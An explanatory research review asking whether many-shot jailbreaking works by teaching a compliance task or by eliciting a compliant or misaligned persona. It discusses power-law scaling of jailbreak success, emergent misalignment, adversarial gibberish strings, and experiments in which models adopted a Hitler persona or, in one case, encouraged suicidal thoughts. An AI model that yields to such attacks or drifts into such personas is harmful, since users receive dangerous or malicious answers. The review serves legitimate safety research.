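# Do Harmful Examples in a Prompt Teach a Task or Elicit a Compliant Persona?

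## What the question is and what each answer predicts

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far. A chat model is a language model that its developer has adapted to continue a dialogue by writing the assistant's next turn. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual format, in which special markers divide the dialogue into roles. System text carries instructions that the model learns to treat as authoritative. User text may contain anything, including typing errors, rudeness and harmful requests. Assistant text is the part that training is meant to improve.

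Developers make such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the assistant's turns become helpful and safe. The part of post-training that makes the model decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, is called refusal training.

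The weights then stay fixed, but the model's behaviour still depends on the prompt. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually supply the French. Each worked example placed before the real question is a demonstration, or shot, and a prompt with n of them is an n-shot prompt. In-context learning is the change in behaviour that such examples produce without changing the weights. It helps with summarising, arithmetic, reasoning and even arbitrary, newly made-up tasks.

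Demonstrations can also show bad conduct. Suppose each one is an invented exchange in which an assistant answers a request that the model would refuse. After a handful of these, a chat model will generally still refuse a harmful request of the same kind, but after enough of them, sometimes hundreds, it may answer. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that this effect, many-shot compliance, grows with the number of shots along the same kind of curve as harmless in-context learning. The paper calls it many-shot jailbreaking, where a jailbreak is any technique that gets a model past its safety training. The effect needs a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts typical windows at about the length of a long essay at the start of 2023, and at several long novels for some models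 a little over a year later.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a developer trains a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, as when a model trained to write insecure code also gives dangerous medical advice. In-context emergent misalignment is the same effect caused by examples in the prompt instead of training.

Many-shot compliance and emergent misalignment are easy to confuse because both involve harmful text in an assistant's turn. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the user is asking for harm. A jailbreak aims to get a helpful answer to a malicious request, whereas in emergent misalignment the model gives a harmful answer to an innocent question. The term "broad" also needs qualifying, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues,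 2026) describes the misalignment as uneven across the questions researchers use to test for it. A model can therefore behave badly on one harmless question and normally on the next.

### A task or a persona

Ackerman and Panickssery's summary of many-shot compliance combines two explanations. They write that, with enough examples, in-context learning overrides safety training, and the model responds as if it were the "fake" assistant of the invented dialogue. The claim that the model responds as a different assistant assumes a good deal more than the claim that learning from examples overrides safety training. Neither explanation is generally accepted. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), a paper about defences, still lists the specific mechanism as unexplained.

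On the task explanation, harmful demonstrations work like translation examples: they specify a mapping from inputs to outputs, which the model applies to the next input. In task learning, the model acquires a mapping from the demonstrations that it did not already favour. In task recognition, the demonstrations only identify a task that the model already learned in training. Recognition is a natural reading here because a chat model has been trained extensively to answer questions, and post-training added refusal as a restriction on that ability. In both cases, the model takes only the demonstrated task from the examples.

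The persona explanation assumes that a language model represents characters, or personas, whose traits go together, so evidence of one trait changes the model's predictions about the others. For example, a character who lies to a friend is less likely to be trustworthy with money. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to chat models. It treats the assistant as a character that the model writes, and post-training as a process that refines this character. It predicts the effect of a training example by considering what sort of character would give that output in response to that input. The persona explanation of many-shot compliance applies the same reasoning to demonstrations in a prompt. An assistant that has just answered two hundred harmful requests is probably not the careful character refined in post-training, and the model writes the next turn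 for whichever character better fits the preceding exchanges.

If the harmful examples teach the model a task, only its compliance should change. If they elicit a compliant persona, its other behaviors should change too, including ones that no example showed.

### Four hypotheses

Each explanation has a narrower and a wider form. For concreteness, suppose that every demonstration shows an assistant helping with fraud.

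The narrowest possibility is that the model learns a mapping that applies only to the topic of the examples. After examples about fraud, it would answer questions about fraud but refuse questions about weapons or hate speech as often as before.

A broader possibility is that the model learns a compliance rule, "answer whatever the user asks", with no other traits attached. This is still a task, though a very general one. A practical counterpart is what Anil and colleagues call a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no training in harmlessness.

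A compliant persona helps with any request, including harmful ones, but does not intend to harm the user. Unlike the rule, it has a character. Which traits would accompany its compliance is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the characters in the model's pre-training data. The persona might be more casual than the usual assistant, place more value on free access to information, or describe itself as a system without restrictions.

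A misaligned persona is reckless, deceptive or malicious, even when the user asks something harmless. It would also answer the questions about fraud, though for worse reasons.

The persona a model should infer depends partly on the demonstrations. Marks and colleagues point out that insecure code is evidence of malice if the user didn't ask for it, but is consistent with helpfulness if they did. Applied to prompts, this reasoning suggests that the compliant persona better fits ordinary many-shot demonstrations, because in each of them the user requests harmful material and gets it. The demonstrations used to study in-context emergent misalignment point towards a misaligned persona, because in them someone asks an innocent question about savings and receives ruinous advice. The distinction is not clean, since an assistant that will help anybody defraud a stranger shows at least some indifference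 to the stranger, but it is a reason not to expect the same result from both kinds of prompt.

The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts after ordinary many-shot demonstrations, compared with the same model given no demonstrations.

| Hypothesis | (a) Harmful requests on new topics | (b) Harmless questions | (c) Traits never demonstrated (tone, values, self-description) |
|---|---|---|---|
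| Topic-bound mapping | Refusal, as before | Normal, helpful answers | No change |
| Compliance rule | Compliance | Normal, helpful answers | No change |
| Compliant persona | Compliance | Helpful answers that do the user no harm | Several traits shift together, towards a character that refuses nobody |
| Misaligned persona | Compliance, perhaps with deceptive or sabotaged answers | Some reckless, deceptive or malicious answers | Several traits shift together, towards malice or recklessness |

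Transfer to new topics is evidence against the topic-bound mapping, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three answers. A general rule predicts transfer as well as a persona does, so transfer alone isn't evidence of a persona. It is also weaker evidence against the mapping when the demonstrations are broad. If they cover ten kinds of harm, the "topic" the model has learned may be harmful requests in general, which would make the mapping the same as the compliance rule.

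The compliance rule and the compliant persona make the same predictions for both kinds of question and differ only in (c). They are hard to tell apart for two reasons. First, demonstrations have their own tone, and a model that copies a chatty style from two hundred chatty answers has learned a format. A fair test has to look at traits that were absent from every example, such as the model's opinions on an unrelated subject or what it says it is. Second, a compliant persona with no distinctive trait besides compliance would be the compliance rule under another name, so defenders of the persona explanation need to name a further trait before anyone tests for it.

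When the user in the demonstrations asked for the harmful content, only the misaligned persona explanation predicts harm to a user who then asks something harmless. Neither form of the task explanation predicts this, and a compliant persona has no reason to hurt the person it is helping. When the demonstrations instead pair innocent questions with bad advice, the task explanation can also predict harm, because "give bad advice" is a rule that a model could learn and apply to other subjects. Telling the two explanations apart in that case also requires column (c). A result of no harm is weaker evidence against a misaligned persona than it looks, because a malicious character may not act on its malice in every reply.

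The hypotheses also have consequences for prompts that mix harmful and harmless demonstrations. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) sets out the possibilities. If the context teaches a generic rule that the assistant complies, then an example of the assistant supplying a recipe should count as much as one of it helping with a fraud, and only the total number of demonstrations should matter. Alternatively, the examples may work as evidence against the model's habit of refusing. Only the harmful examples would then count, because a chat model answers harmless requests anyway. Or harmless examples may have their own effect, either by priming the model to cooperate or by reinforcing the usual helpful and harmless assistant. The last effect, which would lower compliance, fits a persona account best, since the recipe would matter for what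 it suggests about the character who supplied it.

### Two explanations that need neither

Many-shot compliance might also come about without the model acquiring a task or inferring a character.

One rival explanation is that the model obeys an implied request to imitate. Two hundred answers in one style, followed by an empty space for the next, look much like an instruction to continue in that style, and chat models learn to follow instructions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes demonstrations, which propose a way of responding, from retrieved documents, which supply claims for the model to weigh, and tool outputs, which report on the state of something external. It uses the term "continuation framing" for presenting text as behaviour to continue rather than information to consult. Afonin and colleagues similarly conjecture that in-context emergent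 misalignment involves a conflict between two trained tendencies, giving safe responses and following the pattern that the context implies. On this view, the model's character need not have changed, and the model can represent an answer as harmful and still produce it.

If that is right, harmful answers should have little effect when they appear as source material, and an explicit instruction to put safety ahead of the pattern should restore refusal. A persona account can also explain the first result, because text quoted from a third party is poor evidence about the assistant and so should not much change the character the model infers. The instruction is a somewhat better test, though an instruction can also shift a persona. The strongest test would be whether the model behaves differently on matters that the implied request does not cover.

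The other rival explanation is that refusal weakens in long or unusual prompts. Safety training may consist mostly of short conversations, so a prompt as long as a novel would be far outside what it covered. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, suggest a similar explanation for the general decline in performance on very long inputs, and the same gap in training could plausibly affect refusal. Anil and colleagues raise a similar possibility about prompts in unfamiliar formats. If this explanation is right, the content of the demonstrations should hardly matter, and irrelevant text of the same length should weaken refusal about as much. However, unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict weaker refusal, because a model might refuse more often when a prompt is unfamiliar.

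Weakened refusal is hard to distinguish from the compliance rule because its row in the table would be the same: compliance on new topics, normal answers to harmless questions, and no change in other traits. Only a control for length and format can separate the two, and an experiment that compares many harmful demonstrations with an empty prompt lacks this control.

### What depends on the answer

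The answer bears on whether a defence can block harmful demonstrations without impairing ordinary learning from examples. Anil and colleagues warn that this may be hard if the same circuits, meaning the parts of the network that carry out a given computation, underlie both. Anthropic notes that limiting the length of prompts would stop many-shot compliance entirely, but this would also remove the benefits of long prompts. If the demonstrations work by changing the assistant's character, developers could try to keep that character stable while still letting the model learn translation, or anything else that does not depend on who is speaking. If the demonstrations work by teaching a task, developers do not have that option, and a defence has to train the model not to learn certain mappings. Ackerman and Panickssery aim for a defence of that kind, which resists demonstrations of misconduct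 while preserving the ability to pick up a numerical pattern from examples. Its success would not show which explanation is correct, because a model can learn to recognise harmful demonstrations however they work.

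## Learning a task from examples

The task explanation comes from research on harmless in-context learning, most of which uses text classification. A typical prompt contains a few film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabeled review for the model to label. This kind of task is convenient because researchers can change only the labels and see what the model was relying on.

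### Recognising a task and learning one

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompt examples with random ones. They tested 12 models on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. The largest model was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, whereas a model that learned from the examples how to match inputs to labels should have fallen to chance. Scores fell further when unrelated sentences replaced the example inputs (3 to 16 points in three of the four setups tested) and when random English words replaced the labels (5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly). The examples apparently showed what sort of input to expect and which answers were allowed, and the models could already match one to the other.

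This is almost pure task recognition. Later work found that it describes larger models less well. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Following the examples then meant going against what the words mean. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50 per cent. Small models hardly changed their answers. A large OpenAI model of the period, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with all of them flipped. Size may not be the only factor, since the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance.

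Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, an early form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. With flipped labels, the original models' accuracy could fall as low as 31 per cent, while the tuned models never did much worse than guessing. Instruction tuning made it harder for examples to override what the models had already learned, but it also made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Of all the classification experiments, those with flipped labels most resemble many-shot compliance, because in both cases the demonstrations contradict something the model learned in training.

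Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning. They tested recognition by giving the examples random labels, which left the models no correct pairings to learn from. To isolate learning, they removed all hints about the task from the prompt and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels, reassigning them for every prompt so that nothing from pre-training could help. With random labels, even models of 350 million parameters beat chance after eight examples, but accuracy did not improve with more examples or larger models. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose with both the number of examples and model size. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless symbols as with the correct labels.

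Many-shot compliance grows over hundreds of examples, which resembles task learning. But recognizing a known task might also take hundreds of examples if refusal training has made that task very improbable, because the examples would have to overcome that training. Pan and colleagues did not test this case, since nothing in the model's training opposed the tasks they used.

Follow-up work supports the idea that a model's existing tendencies still influence it even when there are many examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared default and flipped labels, using as many examples as each model could take, and found that performance was usually significantly worse with flipped labels. A learner without preconceptions would find both equally easy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context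 Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one is less sharp than the experiments suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle arbitrary symbols by relating the pattern to concepts it already has, in which case task learning would be an advanced kind of recognition.

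### How the model carries a task to the new question

Language models of this type split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process them in a series of layers. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers have proposed two kinds of head as the mechanism behind in-context learning.

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. Suppose the text contained token A followed by token B, and A has just appeared again. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the identity of the one before it. The induction head uses these marks to find B, the token that followed A, and makes B more probable as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that such heads also play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying.

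Function vectors are more abstract. To find one, researchers run a model on many prompts for the same task, such as giving the capital of a country, and average the output of each attention head. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer define the task, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The heads that produce the most recovery are the function-vector heads. Their combined average output is the function vector, and adding it to the model's internal state while it processes a question without examples makes it do the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the most influential heads attended mainly to the answer in each example, and only some of them also passed the test for induction heads.

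The best evidence on which kind of head matters more comes from switching heads off. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Switching off function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on few-example tasks. Switching off induction heads did too, but when the researchers spared those that also scored highly as function-vector heads, the loss in models above a billion parameters was no greater than from switching off random heads. They attribute the conflict with the 2022 paper mostly to its measure of in-context learning, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Induction heads do matter for that measure. Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads early in training, so induction may be a step towards the function-vector mechanism.

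Induction heads still play a role in more recent accounts. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored heads on whether their output points towards the set of possible labels (recognition) or towards the right label over the others (learning). Mostly different heads did the two jobs, and most induction heads did recognition. In the film example, they would help to make "positive" and "negative" the available answers without choosing between them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced two-class tasks through three models of three to four billion parameters and found that the heads that fetch the label work like induction heads, but match on a class of input instead of an identical token. The two mechanisms may therefore differ partly in how abstract the match is.

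According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), the function vector for n examples is roughly a weighted sum of n smaller vectors, one for each example, with more weight on examples that make the task unambiguous. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that adding a fixed vector can produce only a restricted class of predictors, and proposes a correction that depends on the question the model is processing.

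Function-vector heads are the best-supported explanation of how models learn a task from about ten examples with short answers. None of these experiments involved refusals, hundreds of examples or answers several paragraphs long, so applying the result to many-shot compliance requires further argument.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues supply that argument, and it depends on the shape of a curve. They took particular harmful answers, measured how probable each model made them after n demonstrations, and averaged over many requests. On every harmful task they tried, the results fitted the equation

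average of −log P(harmful answer after n shots) = C n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side is a negative log-probability, so a lower value means a more probable answer. It can change while the harmful answer is still too improbable to appear when researchers sample the model's replies. K is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows. If K is zero, the equation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C sets the intercept and the exponent α sets how steeply the line falls. If K were zero and α were 0.5, four times as many examples would halve the left-hand side, whether the number went from 1 to 4 or from 50 to 200.

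Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six harmless question-answering datasets, which covered trivia, common sense and logic among other things. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. The exponents were similar across four categories of harmful request, from hateful content to deception.

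Their result on post-training matters most for safety. The researchers tracked how the curve changed during supervised learning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for good ones. Both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer started out less probable. Neither reduced the exponent, so a long enough prompt can still offset the training. If α is again 0.5, K is zero, and post-training doubles C, the model needs four times as many demonstrations to reach the same probability as before.

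These results come from 2023 models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B), and some later models behave differently. When Dai and Patel gave four newer models up to 128 demonstrations, compliance stayed low in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. This does not show that its exponent is near zero, because Dai and Patel counted refusals, and the refusal rate can stay the same while the probability of a harmful answer rises from one very small value to another. Still, if compliance rose only with more demonstrations than any available prompt can hold, the model would be protected in practice.

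The finding that post-training did not change the exponent also affects how to interpret the flipped-label experiments. Wei and colleagues' instruction-tuned models seemed unable to follow flipped labels when given 16 examples per class. But testing with only one number of examples can't distinguish a model that never follows flipped labels from one that needs more examples to do so.

### What a shared curve can show

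Anil and colleagues infer from these curves that the mechanisms behind many-shot compliance are related to those behind in-context learning. They rightly claim only "some evidence" for this.

The harmless and harmful tests differ in model as well as task. The harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, whereas the harmful tests used chat models. Some of the harmful tests also did not ask for harmful help. The plot covering models from several developers uses a yes-or-no questionnaire on psychopathy. Endorsing a callous statement in one word has a lot in common with labelling a film review, so it is not very surprising if the two produce similar curves. The curves for actual requests for harmful help come from Claude 2.0.

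The exact form of the curve is also uncertain. The equation gives an infinite value at n = 0, so the paper is not strictly correct to describe the intercept as the probability without examples. An appendix offers a "bounded" law that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is an additional fitted parameter. This law stays finite at n = 0 and fits short prompts better, though the paper acknowledges that the extra parameter may explain the better fit.

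Model size complicates the argument. In the same appendix, a law in which size affects only the floor, not the exponent, fits two harmless datasets, one of questions that invite common misconceptions and one of school mathematics. That law failed on the psychopathy questionnaire. Taken at face value, larger models learned harmful tasks faster but learned some harmless ones no faster, whereas the argument needs size to have the same effect on both. The appendix results come from an older family of models, so the models rather than the tasks may explain the contrast. Even so, the paper's own data do not uniformly show that larger models learn faster in context.

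Even if the two sets of curves matched perfectly, that would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because very different processes produce power laws. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model gets many independent attempts at the same problem and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The negative logarithm of that is close to (1 − p)^k when k is large, so on any single problem it falls exponentially. But across a set of problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law, because enough problems had a tiny p to slow the decline. This happened both in mathematics and in repeated attempts to get past safety training, even though the model learns nothing from one attempt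 to the next. The result is not a rival explanation of the 2024 data, because Anil and colleagues average logarithms, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues take the logarithm of an average.

Earlier research on learning curves has also had trouble inferring a mechanism from a curve's shape. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, covers a long dispute among psychologists over whether individuals improve exponentially and only their average follows a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms whose power laws are "indistinguishable in shape". In the toy model of *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), almost any distribution of data gives an error that shrinks roughly as 1/n, and the paper concludes that this result is too common to help explain observed power laws.

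The mechanism proposed by Anil and colleagues has a version of this difficulty. In their simplified model, each demonstration leaves a summary on its last token, and one attention head averages the n summaries and passes the average on to the new question. Random variation in the average shrinks as examples accumulate, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks as 1/n. They suggest a second possible source of this trend, the head's attention to the first token of the text, whose share also shrinks as 1/n. Both causes therefore give the same exponent within one simple model. That exponent is fixed at −1, whereas the exponents they measured changed with model size. They left testing these mechanisms to future work. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* has since provided some support for the averaging step, though on ordinary tasks.

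The post-training result has the same weakness when used as evidence for the task explanation. We would expect an unchanged exponent if refusal training lowers the starting probability of compliance and leaves in-context learning intact. We would also expect it if refusal training makes a compliant persona improbable at the outset but leaves the model just as responsive to evidence for that persona. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives curves of this kind by assuming that evidence for one concept over another accumulates gradually, and a persona could be one of those concepts.

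An intervention would provide better evidence than another curve. If switching off a chat model's function-vector heads removed both its many-shot compliance and its ability to learn harmless tasks from examples, the case that the two share a mechanism would be much stronger.

### What the task could be

Even if the machinery is shared, we still need to say what task the demonstrations convey, because every question in the prompt is different. Two hundred answers about fraud and forgery do not contain the answer to the next question, so whatever the model writes about the new subject comes from its training. Likewise, the examples in a translation prompt do not contain the French for the last word on the list. The demonstrations therefore convey at most a rule for responding to a certain sort of request with a certain sort of answer.

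Many-shot compliance therefore falls between recognition and learning. The model can already answer questions, but answering requests it has learned to refuse is new, or at least goes against its training, as following flipped labels does. This makes "task learning" a slightly misleading name. It would be more accurate to say that the examples overturn the model's trained choice between answering and refusing, both of which it can already do.

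Only experiments can show how broad the rule is. In Anil and colleagues' tests, examples from one narrow category did not carry over to another, so the rule can be narrower than "answer whatever the user asks". Dai and Patel also tested that general rule by mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations. They held the total number of demonstrations fixed, at values from 4 to 128, varied the harmful share from none to all, and gave each model 1,404 harmful requests. If every example of compliance had the same effect, the harmful share would make no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share. In GPT-OSS-20B, the differences were small but statistically detectable in the longer prompts.

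This rules out a model that merely counts instances of compliance, but not the compliance rule itself. Harmless examples give a chat model no new information, so only the harmful ones should change its behavior. Consistent with this, adding harmless examples while holding the number of harmful ones constant did not significantly change OLMo's compliance.

In Llama and Gemma, adding harmless examples reduced compliance. Dai and Patel suggest that these examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. A simpler possibility is that the model forms something like a weighted average over its examples, so each harmless one reduces the weight on the harmful ones, whatever it implies about the assistant's character. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither explains why harmless examples very slightly raised compliance in GPT-OSS-20B.

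The effect of harmless examples also depends on the stage of post-training. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo from successive stages. After supervised learning alone, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, as if it had learned from them to cooperate in general. The effect disappeared after the next stage, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only shifts a model's initial tendency to comply. In OLMo at least, it changed what the model learned from the same examples.

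In another experiment, they began every demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase and recorded separately whether the model copied the phrase and whether it complied. Some models readily copied the phrase but still refused, while others complied without copying it. In the classification experiments, format was one of the main cues models used to identify their task. A model that reproduces the format and then refuses has evidently picked up the pattern, so something other than a failure to learn must be stopping it from answering.

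These mechanisms don't settle what else the model picks up from the examples besides the pattern. Function vectors come from experiments in which the examples had little in common except a task. Two hundred exchanges with a compliant assistant also share a character, since the same one gives every answer, and a vector that sums over them could carry information about that character as well as the rule.

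## Inferring a persona from examples

Pre-training exposes a language model to text by many authors, usually without identifying them. Working out what sort of person is writing helps the model predict the next word, because a nurse and a teenager will finish the same sentence differently. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* calls this contextual inference. The model estimates something about whatever produced the text and uses that estimate to predict what comes next. According to the persona explanation, harmful demonstrations work through this ability.

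### The assistant as a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) set out this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* for base models, which have only been pre-trained. Someone can turn such a model into a chatbot by writing the opening of a script, with a short description of a helpful assistant, some sample dialogue and then the user's first line. The most likely continuation is whatever a person who fits the description would say next. They treat this as the same ability to "carry on in the same vein" that lets a model pick up a pattern from examples, so on their account role-play and in-context learning are compatible explanations.

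The role can change after the opening, because each new turn adds to its description or overwrites part of it. A user can therefore lead the chatbot, deliberately or not, into a role its designers never intended. The available roles depend on the training text. For example, stories about rogue AI systems are common, so a rogue AI is an easy character for the model to continue.

Shanahan and colleagues add that the model never commits to one character. They compare it to a player in twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot produces each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, many characters fit the start of a conversation, and each turn rules some out. A handful of harmful answers might leave the careful assistant among the candidates, while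 two hundred would make it a very poor fit.

The paper deals with base models and describes the effect of further training on this picture as unclear. That effect matters here because many-shot compliance is a puzzle about chat models. Marks and colleagues address it with their persona selection model. They propose that pre-training leaves the model with a probability distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each post-training example, an input paired with an output, raises the weight of the hypotheses on which the assistant would give that output and lowers the weight of the others. This narrows the distribution around a helpful and careful character. Because it is still a distribution, the prompt can move it further.

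Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant using only a prompt, which contained fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. On their theory, harmful demonstrations move a chat model away from its default persona in the same way. A model can also move away from that persona without any demonstrations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B, talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, drifted from the assistant character until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

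Marks and colleagues apply their theory to many-shot compliance in one sentence, which describes the demonstrations as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". The only trait in that sentence is compliance, so the claim as stated is hard to distinguish from the compliance rule.

### Traits that go together

A persona implies more than a rule because it links traits. A clear example comes from training rather than prompting. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. The rule "use old names for birds" doesn't explain those answers. But someone who uses such names is more likely than most to be writing in the nineteenth century, and someone writing then could count 38 states.

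They also cite experiments on inoculation prompting, in which training a model on insecure code no longer makes it broadly misaligned if the user in each training example asks for insecure code. These results support their point that insecure code suggests malice only when the user did not ask for it.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports an attempt to measure how tightly traits go together in an unsafe persona. The researchers trained models under many different settings and compared how often the persona appeared on questions like those in training with how often it appeared on other questions. When training could change the whole network, the two rates often followed one consistent line after a transformation that made them easier to compare, as we would expect if both reflected a single character. However, the slope depended on which layers training could change, and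 it was steeper for earlier layers. How far a trait spreads therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the character.

Other work questions whether these characters are coherent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) conclude that their findings call the persona's consistency into question. In *LLM Assistant Personas Seem Increasingly Incoherent*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes a subjective impression that assistants' personas have become less coherent as models have become more capable. If traits are only loosely connected, the persona explanation makes weaker predictions, and finding that one trait did not change would be weaker evidence against it.

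### Objections to the persona selection model

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory explains results only after the fact. It accounts for models becoming malicious after training on insecure code, but if they had stayed benign, a defender could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than evil, so the assistant should have stayed well-meaning. A co-author replied that the code was too blatantly unsafe to pass for carelessness, and that the theory requires only that malice become more common than it was before training. The co-author also pointed to the bird names, where finding no effect could hardly have supported the theory, and the commenter admitted that this case was harder to explain either way.

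A different problem is that some behaviour does not seem to belong to any character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a sentence in the user's turn, not the assistant's. The user was tossing a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. In one version, the model continued 88 per cent of the time with the outcome that selected the preferred task and 1 per cent of the time with the other. The base model behind it usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues also find that chat models strongly resist writing some extremely harmful material even when the text is not a dialogue.

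These results suggest that post-training puts some of the model's aversion to harm outside the assistant's character. On one view that Marks and colleagues consider, the model simulates characters but passes everything they say through something like a content filter, which would remain even if the character were replaced. If refusal works partly this way, a complete persona explanation of many-shot compliance would also have to account for how the demonstrations get past the filter.

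A model can also comply without any plausible change of character. Researchers have used optimisation to find strings of near-gibberish that make some chat models answer harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model infers from such a string that the assistant would be more likely to help. They treat the strings as exploiting a bug that corrupts the model's portrayal of the assistant. If they are right, compliance alone is weak evidence of which character the model is portraying.

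*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues more broadly that persona theory does not fully explain how AI systems behave now or will behave in future. One worry in the discussion of Marks and colleagues' post is that heavy reinforcement learning could turn the assistant into something unlike any character in the pre-training text. Marks and colleagues leave this open, but their impression is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially.

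### A test with harmless facts

Most of this evidence comes from training. A 2026 study by Berczi, Kim and colleagues is the cleanest test of the same idea in a prompt. They gave chat models short questions and answers containing facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born, without naming him. Each fact was harmless by itself, and none concerned politics or ethics, so if a model gave objectionable answers on other subjects, it could not have copied them from the examples.

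The researchers measured the model's identity and alignment as they added facts. To test identity, they asked five biographical questions, including its name and year of birth. To test alignment, they asked five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about gender roles and whom it would invite to a dinner party. They put each question in a separate conversation with the same facts and repeated this 20 times. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers and scored alignment from 0 to 100.

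The rate at which Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50 per cent at about 6 facts and nearly 100 per cent by 15. Its alignment score on the five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The post also reports alignment of only 20 to 30 per cent with 32 facts, but does not explain how that figure relates to the score of 53.

The size of the drop depended on the choice of questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to about 74. These questions covered daily life, science and ethics, AI and society, and topics that researchers use to test for emergent misalignment. On the emergent misalignment questions, the score fell from about 91 to about 68. Berczi and colleagues explain that the persona makes little difference to many of the other questions, especially those on AI and society. A persona account should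 predict roughly this pattern, since Hitler left no opinions on AI. But the fall to 53 comes from questions that invite a character to give its views, so it is a poor estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed overall.

GPT-4.1 was less affected. It identified as Hitler at most about 90 per cent of the time, and its alignment fell only to between 70 and 80 per cent. Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern as Llama but needed more facts, and GPT-OSS was the most resistant.

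A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec largely rules out the possibility that any odd prompt of this kind degrades a model's answers. Across nine personas and thirteen models, identification with the persona passed 50 per cent within 3 to 10 facts. Models took on harmless personas completely with almost no misalignment, while harmful personas produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions at rates of up to 80 per cent. The misalignment therefore depended on the character, and not only on the prompt's format or length.

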